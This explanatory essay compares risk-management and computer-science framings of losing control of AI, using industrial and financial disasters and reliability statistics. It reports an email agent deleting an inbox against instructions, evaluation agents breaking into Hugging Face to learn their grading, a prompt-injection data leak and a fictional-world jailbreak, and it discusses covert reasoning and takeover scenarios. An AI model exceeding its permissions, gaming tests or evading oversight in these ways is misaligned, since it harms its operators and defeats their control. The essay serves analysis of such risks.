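# Is out-of-control AI a risk-management problem or a computer science problem?

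## What do the two descriptions of the problem mean?

"Out-of-control AI" and "loss of control" both refer to situations in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot promptly stop or reverse. The mathematician I. J. Good raised this concern in 1965, before such systems existed. He wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now requires developers to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

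People who take the danger of out-of-control AI seriously disagree about what sort of problem it is. Many computer scientists describe it as the unsolved technical problem of how to train a powerful system to reliably do what its developers intend. Some risk professionals describe it as a management problem like those that banks, nuclear plants and airlines already face, in which some failures will happen and the job is to keep them rare and survivable. Which description people accept affects where money goes and who takes charge.

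### Loss of control, small and large

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. Yue told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her inbox without asking. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Yue had first tried the agent on a small test mailbox, where it followed the instruction. Her real mailbox was much larger, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, the step that shortens the record of a session to fit the model's limited working memory. The agent deleted hundreds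 of emails, according to the summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

The catastrophic cases are hypothetical. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) presents a plan for one in which a capable system seeks power and works against the people trying to contain it. Responders would cut off the networks and data centres it runs on. In the worst class of incident, they would also shut down electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to society to prevent something worse. Even that may fail, because the system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to restart when the power returns.

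Writers disagree on whether one term should cover both cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve it for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control" where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they explicitly distinguish this from today's misbehaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, similarly requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The incident with Yue's inbox meets neither definition, since she eventually got to her computer. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the term once a human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes, without specifying how large the harm must be. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of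 Control*, define control even more broadly as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose some of it to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

A scale sorts these cases better than a single dividing line. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), which gives three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, and perhaps costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The inbox case is a deviation. Gruetzemacher's case is bounded if the responders succeed and may become strict if they fail.

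Loss of control is common enough to count and study under the wide definition. No past cases meet the narrow definition, so anyone estimating how likely it is in that sense has to rely on something other than past cases.

### The computer science description

A conventional programmer writes down what a program should do at each step, whereas the developers of a modern AI model write an objective that scores the model's outputs. A training procedure, rather than a person, then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well. On the computer science view, the danger starts with this process, because a model can score well without behaving as its developers wanted.

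In the basic example from Bengio and colleagues, developers may train a model to predict the next word in a text when they want a product that gives people accurate and helpful information. These two aims only partly overlap, and adding another objective can change the mismatch without removing it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a chatbot that developers train to earn high satisfaction ratings. It may learn to agree with users because agreement earned good ratings in training, and then confirm their dangerous misconceptions once it is released to the public.

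An argument known as instrumental convergence links a flattering chatbot to the much more serious case of a system that resists its operators. As Uuk and colleagues describe it, an agent can reach almost any objective more easily if it has more resources, stays switched on and keeps people from interfering, so an agent that pursues its goal strongly enough will tend to seek all three. A slightly wrong goal would be sufficient if the agent pursued it competently enough, even without malice or a desire for power for its own sake. This is a theoretical argument about capable agents, and how far existing systems behave this way is a separate, empirical question.

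Developers also cannot simply look inside a model to check for harmful behaviour, because researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Bengio and colleagues observe that computer scientists cannot yet offer the robust, numerical assurances about specific harmful behaviours that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide.

If the trouble comes from how people build these systems, the remedy is research into building them differently. The largest part of that research is alignment, the technical task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works internally, so that people could detect a bad goal before it affects the model's behaviour. Verification aims to establish that a system stays within stated limits, in its strongest form by mathematical proof. *The 2026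 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* arranges its agenda for building trustworthy systems similarly, from specifying a system's purpose to designing it and then verifying that it works as specified. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, was an early landmark that turned a loose set of worries about AI accidents into research problems for machine learning.

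Alignment and control are different things. Uuk and colleagues call alignment with the developer "sufficient but not necessary" for control, because a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but good enough safety measures might also keep a misaligned one under control. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, systems might still malfunction occasionally, because malfunctions are hard to rule out in advance.

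### The risk-management description

Risk managers start from the premise that no complex system is perfectly safe, so they try to find the ways in which it can fail, limit the damage and make sure that people can recover. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, sophisticated systems behaved in ways that their operators could not correct in time, despite extensive testing. In *AI Risk* (2023), Brown, a former chief risk officer of a large hedge fund, complains that official AI guidance leaves out the best practices of risk management.

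Risk management is a continuing process of five steps. Suppose that a company wants an agent like Yue's to handle its employees' email.

1. Identify the risks. The staff list what could go wrong: the agent might delete messages in bulk, send a confidential contract to the wrong person, or obey a malicious instruction that an outsider has hidden in an incoming email.
2. Assess them. For each item the staff estimate how often it might happen and how bad it would be. They run the agent on a copy of a full-sized mailbox, since Yue's trial on a small one gave false comfort.
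3. Decide which are acceptable. Management compares the estimates with limits that it set beforehand. It might tolerate losing a day's messages that the company can restore, and refuse any real chance of leaking a client's contract.
4. Reduce the rest. The company withholds the permission to delete permanently, requires a person to approve outgoing attachments, makes nightly backups and installs a stop button that works from a phone.
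5. Assign responsibility. One named employee may switch the agent off, receives reports of mishaps and repeats the exercise after every major update.

Standards and authors divide the process differently. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) begin with a planning stage, which sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk. They leave out governance, which applies to all five of their stages, to keep their review manageable. Bengio and colleagues merge the second and third steps and put governance at the centre. Both schemes involve much the same work.

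The company can take all of these precautions without anyone knowing why the agent dropped its instruction. This makes the approach attractive, but it also opens it to an obvious criticism. The precautions in step four are only as good as the list in step one, and people made that list by imagining what a system they do not fully understand might do.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk analysts often break a risk into three factors:

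risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of harm, which enters the formula as a probability. Exposure is the value of what the harm could reach, and vulnerability is the share of that value that would be lost. Benthall (2026) applies the formula to AI in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, but the company's email is a simpler example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has a 2% chance each year of deleting everything within its reach, that it can reach 50,000 messages, and that 80% of them exist nowhere else. The expected loss is 0.02 × 50,000 × 0.8, or 800 messages a year. Better training that halved the hazard would cut this to 400, confining the agent to a folder of 5,000 messages would cut it to 80, and backups that left only 1% of messages unrecoverable would cut it to 10.

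In this example, the cheapest and most ordinary measure does the most good, and it doesn't change the agent. Benthall makes a similar point about extinction. In many scenarios, people are killed by an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes the weapon or virus easier to build or use. In those cases, stronger public health institutions and nuclear disarmament would reduce the danger whatever happens in AI research.

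However, the formula has a weakness here. If the hazard can affect the other two factors, a planner cannot set their values separately and multiply. An earthquake does not cause people to move closer to the fault, but Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced future AI systems might manipulate users into granting them wider access and permissions, which would increase exposure.

### Risk and uncertainty

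The formula also needs a number for the hazard. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where such a number exists, from uncertainty, where it does not. People know the odds of a risk either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases, as with fire insurance. An uncertain case is too unlike earlier ones for anyone to put well-founded odds on it, so people have to act on judgement. Knight thought this explained why businesses earn profits, since a firm can insure against a known risk and count the premium as a cost, but it cannot insure against uncertainty.

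A company that ran agents on thousands of mailboxes for a year could count the runaway deletions and replace the invented 2% with a measured figure. Nobody can get a figure this way for a system permanently escaping human control. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood, nature and timing of that event "unusually ambiguous". After grading 19 experimental studies, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but they say the phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability.

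Risk managers' everyday vocabulary obscures this distinction. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, the general one, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers both of Knight's categories. ISO/IEC Guide 51, for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm, which appears to require knowing the odds. A risk manager who promises to "manage the risk" of runaway AI may therefore be promising to calculate it or only to prepare for it. People can often prepare by reducing exposure and vulnerability, even without knowing how large the hazard is.

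### Three versions of the claim

The statement that out-of-control AI is a risk-management problem has three possible meanings, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

The strongest reading of the risk-management description is that risk management should replace technical research. Society would stop waiting for a solution to alignment and rely on restricted access, emergency shutdown and recovery. These safeguards would have to work regardless of what happens inside the system, so the proposal fails if even one indispensable safeguard depends on understanding the system.

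A more moderate reading is that risk management should direct technical research. People trained in risk would decide which failures matter most, how much danger is tolerable and what evidence a developer must produce before releasing a model, and computer scientists would work to produce that evidence. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish roughly follow this model. It depends on researchers being able to produce the evidence when asked, but a manager can ask for a numerical assurance long before anyone knows how to give one.

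The mildest reading is that risk management should supplement technical research. Gruetzemacher comes close to this view, arguing that existing work deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, and that planning for what to do after control is lost deserves separate study. Few people would object to this in principle. The dispute is over how much such planning would achieve, because an emergency plan that works against a runaway email agent may do very little against an adversary that has read it.

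Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing advanced AI by cause. Some persist because scientists have not reached a consensus, others because AI practice conflicts with established risk frameworks, and others because organisations fail to carry out what everyone already agrees on. Better management could fix much of the last group right away. If the worst dangers come mainly from the first group, the replacement version fails, and the other two versions depend on how soon the necessary science is done.

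## Why would runaway AI resemble a market crash or an industrial accident?

The case for giving risk managers more say over AI rests on the idea that runaway AI would unfold like a market crash or a nuclear accident. If so, people who have spent their careers on such disasters already know a good deal about it. Aaron Brown, who was chief risk officer of the hedge fund AQR Capital Management for ten years, has argued this in a series of articles for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, a professional body for financial risk managers.

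### Brown's argument

Brown started from the official documents of 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January. In the autumn, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Brown objected that the order and the declaration focused on the danger of letting computers control important functions. Computers have flown aircraft and run power grids for decades, and engineers know how such systems go wrong. He thought AI posed a different danger, which none of the documents addressed.

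Brown called the older danger, a bug in an ordinary program, "blind". Such a bug has random effects, most of them minor. It can damage only what the program controls, and people notice the damage and shut the computer down. An AI system, by contrast, receives an objective and works out for itself how to reach it, so a carelessly chosen objective can lead to systematic and even planned harm. Brown's example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL correctly calculates that the astronauts are lowering the mission's chance of success, and sets out to kill them. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) likewise describes HAL as frightening because it follows the logic of its mission.

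Brown concluded from this that the damage has no natural boundary. A conventional computer in a nuclear plant might cause a meltdown there, but it cannot crash the stock market, whereas an AI system might contact other computers to pursue its objective. Brown also concluded that testing cannot catch a system capable of evading tests. The executive order called for testing AI before using it in life-critical systems, a method Brown considered right for ordinary programs but not for AI.

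Brown next criticised the use of expected values. An expected value is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Brown praised NIST for recognising that the aim is to choose a sensible level of risk, since avoiding all risk would also mean giving up the benefits. But he rejected its reliance on estimated probabilities, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "ludic fallacy", the mistake of treating life as if it had the known odds of a casino game. Suppose, for example, that a project will either earn $1 billion or lose $100 billion. If the chance of the loss is 0.1%, the expected value is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, a gain of about $0.9 billion. If the chance is 2%, the expected value is a loss of about $1 billion. The decision depends on whether the probability is above or below roughly 1%, and nobody has the data to determine that for a radically new technology.

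Brown's last step was to propose that, before handing a system over to AI, people build in manual overrides that the AI cannot control and does not know about. A steering wheel that only sends a signal to a car's computer does not qualify, because the computer can ignore the signal. Brown also wanted developers to consider building simple moral rules into the foundations of every AI system, as Isaac Asimov imagined for robots, although he acknowledged that Asimov's stories are largely about how such rules go wrong.

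Brown's claim about testing, which he illustrated with the fictional computer HAL, has since gained some support. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the episode in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* and note that "rogue" agents are still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Even so, test scores are hard to trust when the systems being tested will attack another company to learn how they are graded.

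The advice to keep overrides secret is weaker. Developers train models on huge quantities of published text, which could easily include Brown's own article, so a dependable override would have to work on a system that knows about it. Somebody would also have to design the override and the moral rules, so Brown's proposals are instructions to engineers. They give much more support to the view that risk managers should direct technical work than to the view that risk managers should replace it.

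In a later article, *Rethinking Technology Risk*, Brown (2024) criticises what he calls "guns, gates and guards", the approach of listing dangers and building a barrier against each. He argues that barriers work only against anticipated dangers and usually fail even then, because people and nature get around them. For example, in 1978, when the only remaining smallpox viruses were in laboratories under the strictest containment, a photographer at Birmingham Medical School caught the disease and died. Brown would keep the barriers but add contingency plans for when something gets out, and would change the financial incentives that reward people for evading the rules.

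Brown (2025), in *The Dangers of AI*, goes further and treats human manipulation of AI as the larger short-term threat. He cites an experiment by the security firm Cato Networks, in which a researcher who had never written malware told three AI systems a story set in an invented world where stealing passwords was legal. All three wrote code that extracted passwords from the Chrome browser. The danger here is deliberate, but the intent is a person's, which is a more familiar problem for a bank's security staff than a scheming computer.

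### Borrowing from other industries

Malcolm Murray makes a less dramatic case in *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a commentary for the online magazine AI Frontiers. He thinks AI developers have reinvented risk management in isolation. They start with what the technology can do, when he thinks they should start with a full scenario of how harm would come about. Developers will underestimate some risks if they ignore what a criminal stands to gain, and overestimate others if they ignore the obstacles society puts in the way.

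Murray accepts that no single industry faces a risk like AI. He breaks the risk into four traits and, for each trait, finds a field with experience of it.

| Trait of AI risk | Field with experience of it | What AI developers could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| It changes quickly | Finance | A named owner for each type of risk, with regular meetings of all the owners |
| It often involves an adversary | Cybersecurity | Separate analysis of the attacker's strength and the organisation's defences |
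| It takes many forms | Enterprise risk management, which covers all the risks of a large organisation | Independent auditors both inside and outside the company |
| Much of the harm falls on society | Environmental risk assessment | Joint assessment of different kinds of harm, using different kinds of evidence |

These are mostly ways of organising people, and a company could adopt them without knowing how its models work. That makes the proposal practical but limited. A committee of risk owners can respond quickly to a threat that someone has noticed, but it does nothing to reveal a threat hidden inside a model. The traits also occur together in AI, while each field has mainly had to deal with one or two of them. An environmental assessment can take years, but Murray himself points out that a new model can make earlier risk calculations obsolete within months.

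Some people in finance doubt that existing methods will transfer even within their own industry. Michael Hsu, who headed a US federal bank regulator until February 2025, warns in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) against assuming that AI is "close enough" to something banks already manage. Banks have separate rules for the models that calculate their risks, for software and for services they buy from outside. A chatbot calculates outputs, carries out tasks and usually comes from an outside supplier, so it falls under all three sets of rules, but none of them fits it properly. Hsu recalls that banks and regulators once treated very different securities as equally safe because they all carried an AAA rating. The shared rating hid the risk and encouraged people to take more of it, which contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

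Yee-Sobraques, who worked in risk management at Citibank and the insurer AIG, makes a related objection in *The Infinite Surface* (2026). Standard frameworks assume that a failure has a traceable point of entry, such as a faulty update, where staff can put a control. She describes five recent attacks that share no entry point, including a video call with a fake finance director that cost a company in Hong Kong $25 million, and an email whose hidden instructions led Microsoft's Copilot to send out confidential data. No single control would have covered more than one. She would judge organisations mainly by how many seconds they take to contain an incident. This is still risk management, but it doesn't try to list every risk.

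### Who knows how disasters unfold?

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues in *Fool's Expertise* (2026), on his blog The Observation Deck, that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how disasters happen. A catastrophe has a long chain of causes that crosses many fields, and someone who understands one link may know little about the rest. This is why the US National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists from several disciplines to the site of an air crash. Cantrill says people who fear that AI will create a pathogen should ask experts in making viruses, and those who fear that it will get hold of nuclear weapons should ask the people who have guarded those weapons for seventy years.

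Cantrill's example of misplaced authority is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better than they could. Radiologists are still working, and Cantrill thinks Hinton got it wrong because he hadn't asked what they do besides read scans. Benthall similarly objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard that is supposed to threaten extinction.

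Cantrill prefers the approach of *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. They consulted six experts on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They chose not to consult AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting how AI would develop. Instead, they asked what capabilities an AI system would need to bring about each outcome.

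That method can show that a route to disaster is much harder than it sounds, but judging whether an AI system has the necessary capabilities, or will have them in two years, requires people who study AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical of extinction warnings, admit that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. A biologist or banker who last looked closely at AI two years ago could easily make the same mistake.

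AI safety researchers mostly saw the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment, while cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists about the immediate cause, since known methods would have prevented the attack, but they add that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved research problem. Not all outside experts are reassuring. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a veteran of counterterrorism and cyberdefence compares that summer's incidents to the signs that officials failed to piece together before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

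Cantrill is right that AI researchers have no special authority on how a pathogen spreads or a power grid fails. But the experts he recommends can judge only the later steps in a disaster, and their answers depend on what they assume about the first.

### Complexity and tight coupling

The best-known theory of industrial accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984. Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they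 are rare.

His leading example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, so when it went off, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. Another instrument wrongly indicated that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half the core melted.

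Each of these faults was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what their instruments showed. AI agents resemble the plant because they connect to email, databases, payment systems and one another, so a fault in one place can show up somewhere else. *Managing the Risks of Agentic AI Requires a Lens of Its Own* (Weldon, 2026) quotes JPMorgan as saying that its challenge is no longer to secure models but to secure agents in "dynamic, interconnected environments". Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. Yee-Sobraques sees this happening where companies use AI to monitor AI, because an attacker can target the monitor as well.

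The comparison is looser for coupling. Physics determines how fast a reactor core overheats without water, but nothing comparable forces a company to let an AI agent delete files or send payments without a delay. People can often add slack to an AI system by requiring approvals or holding actions in a queue, though they may choose not to because speed is much of what they are paying for.

### Speed

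Knight Capital, a large American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight trading servers and missed the last one. A setting that switched on the new code also revived an old function on the eighth server. That function kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff later suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which revived the old function on those servers too.

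This was a blind failure in Brown's sense, with no objective behind it, and it nearly destroyed the company. When a computer acts faster than people can work out what is wrong, Brown's claim that they notice bugs and shut it down is too optimistic.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect AI in banks and trading firms to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In a panic, the first to sell gets the best price, so each firm has a reason to let its system act without waiting for a person. The same pressure exists wherever the slower party loses, as in cyberattack and defence.

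Knight Capital's losses stopped once staff found the fault and disconnected the system. The old function did not copy itself to another machine or disguise its orders. A fast failure like this requires automatic limits and a reliable off switch, which are much easier to build than a defence against a system that is trying to keep running.

### Leverage and crowding

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and about $129 billion of assets. It had borrowed most of the difference, a practice called leverage, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped out the fund.

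The fund mostly bet that gaps between the prices of similar assets would close. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, frightened investors moved into the safest assets, and the gaps widened. Other firms had copied the fund's trades, so they lost money on the same positions and had to sell at the same time. This crowding caused bets that had looked independent to lose money together. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's creditors together, and 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

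Broad permissions can magnify an AI agent's errors, much as borrowed money magnifies an investor's losses. A small error can do far more damage if the agent can change every record in a company than if it only drafts text. Crowding is a closer parallel, because thousands of companies may use the same few models. Danielsson and Uthemann warn of a "risk monoculture" when a handful of suppliers dominate.

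Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the agents are all different and fail independently, about ten companies will have a failure in a typical year. If they all run on one model with a hidden flaw that has a 1% chance of being triggered each year, then on average nothing fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the other year. The average is ten failures a year in both cases. A manager who looked only at the average, or at a few quiet years, would miss the risk of all the agents failing at once.

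Agents might also act together deliberately. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Traders in a crowded trade move together because they share a strategy and a fear of losses. Cooperating agents could also divide up the work, which would make them more dangerous than a crowd.

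### People who react to the controls

When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it began to sway slightly under the crowd. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought them into step with one another and made the bridge sway more. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin used this example in 2002 to explain what they called endogenous risk, which comes from how people in a system react to it and to each other. A storm that shakes a bridge is an exogenous risk, because the walkers do nothing to cause it.

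In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, banks try to make profits on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the remaining day. To survive, they sell risky assets and hoard cash, which pushes prices down and endangers other banks, which then do the same. Each bank acts sensibly, but together they cause the crash. Data from the 999 calm days is of little use for understanding the last one, because the banks' behaviour has changed.

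Controls also change how people behave. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it to control people. If regulators require banks to hold more capital, some banks will find assets that count as capital under the rules but give little protection. Danielsson and Uthemann note that some banks that appeared to have the most capital before 2008 failed anyway. Banks do not announce how they will get around a rule, and often do not know yet, so regulators cannot find their reaction in past data.

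This feature of financial disasters carries over to AI better than any other. If a government forbids the release of any model that fails a certain safety test, developers will have a strong reason to train their models on similar questions, and scores may improve faster than safety does. In finance only people and firms respond to the rule, but in AI the model may respond too, since training rewards whatever behaviour passes the test. Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers fear agents will learn to reason covertly, which would mean that training to pass the test had led them to hide the behaviour it was meant to detect.

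### An opponent instead of an accident

The valve at Three Mile Island stuck open because of a malfunction, not intent. Engineers can make such accidents rarer by adding barriers. If two barriers each fail one time in 100 when needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. This calculation doesn't hold against an opponent that looks for a situation in which both barriers fail.

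Brown's distinction between blind and purposive danger therefore undermines part of the comparison he wants to draw. The more an AI system pursues goals against its operators' wishes, the less it resembles a nuclear accident or Knight's faulty server. It becomes more like fraud, war or a hostile market, where people already expect the other side to study their defences. Banks guard against fraud by dividing the work of making a payment between two employees and by auditing without warning, because they assume a dishonest employee will lie when asked. Traders who guess that a rival must soon sell will sell first, as some did to Long-Term Capital Management. Murray's choice of cybersecurity as a model fits well, because cybersecurity also deals with opponents who study the defences.

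Even this comparison has limits, since the opponents in those fields are human. An auditor has a fair idea of what a dishonest accountant can do, and the accountant cannot run copies of himself. Some AI failures also have no purpose behind them. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, lost its instruction when the software shortened its memory. A company that deploys agents has to prepare for both purposeful and accidental failures, which require different precautions. More testing will usually help against accidental faults, but it may produce only false confidence if the system recognises tests.

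### A hazard that keeps changing

Murray thinks nuclear power is the wrong industry for AI to copy and prefers finance, where conditions change fast, as they do in AI. This is because uranium behaves the same way every year and a reactor may run for decades on one basic design, so its operators can apply the lessons of each mishap to the same machine. AI developers, however, release a new model every few months, and its abilities may differ from those of the last one in ways they discover only after training.

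Financial crises are only a partial match for runaway AI. Markets change quickly and crises differ in their details, but Danielsson and Uthemann trace almost every crisis since 1763 to the same three weaknesses: banks borrow too much, everyone wants the safest assets at the same moment, and nobody can see who is in trouble. Bank supervisors can watch for those weaknesses. Nobody knows yet whether AI failures have a similarly stable set of causes. Mistaken objectives and excessive permissions are good candidates, but researchers have had capable agents to study for only a few years.

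### No rescuer and no second attempt

Outsiders rescued both financial firms. Creditors and the New York Fed stepped in to save Long-Term Capital Management, and a group of investors put $400 million into Knight within days. The losses were also partly transfers, since other traders gained from Knight's bad orders. After Three Mile Island, the rest of the country still had electricity, and American regulators and power companies improved control rooms and operator training. Safety in these industries depends heavily on surviving failures and then fixing what caused them.

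A bounded loss of control could follow the same course. If agents disabled one country's payment system, other countries could send help and engineers could study the failure. In the strict case, where the loss is permanent and affects everyone, nobody would be left outside it to help or to learn from the mistake. An approach that accepts some failures so long as people can recover from them could therefore help only by preventing this one.

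### No record of past catastrophes

Even bankers have little experience of disaster. Danielsson and Uthemann cite figures showing that a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Financial firms produce terabytes of data every day, but almost all of it describes ordinary conditions. There is even less evidence about AI disasters, because AI has so far caused a growing number of small incidents but no catastrophes. Kapoor and Narayanan find these incidents somewhat reassuring. They argue that rogue behaviour became public while it was still fairly harmless, which gives society time to respond. Their argument assumes that the next failures will be only somewhat worse than the last.

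Insurers have faced a similar gap with terrorism, which is both rare and deliberate. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can work out what an attack on a particular building would cost from the number of people inside and the value of the property, without knowing who might attack it or when. A similar exercise for AI could estimate the cost of a week without electricity or card payments, but not how likely such a week is.

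## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Assessing the risk of a disaster means estimating both how much harm it would do and how probable it is. People can estimate the probability by counting past cases, by calculating it from a model of how the event would happen, or by asking experts.

AI has never permanently escaped human control, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a probability. Without such cases, forecasters usually look for a reference class, meaning a set of similar events. A car insurer, for example, uses accidents among similar drivers in the same city. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, lists reference classes that people have tried for human extinction caused by AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and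 accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Humanity's survival so far is not much help either, because people can only look back on a history in which they did not die out, whether the danger was large or small.

### What a clean record can show

Developers can count something more modest. They can run a system many times and check whether it ever does anything dangerous. Suppose that it passes all of *n* trials. If every trial has the same probability *p* of failure, and the trials don't affect one another, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

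(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in a series of trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A company's agents could pass all 1,000 trials and then, carrying out a million tasks a day, fail 3,000 times a day. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial failed.

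Aviation engineers encountered this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

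Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

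Some engineers hoped to get around the problem by having three teams write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. When a company uses one AI model to check another, the two could also fail together, especially if both learned from much the same text.

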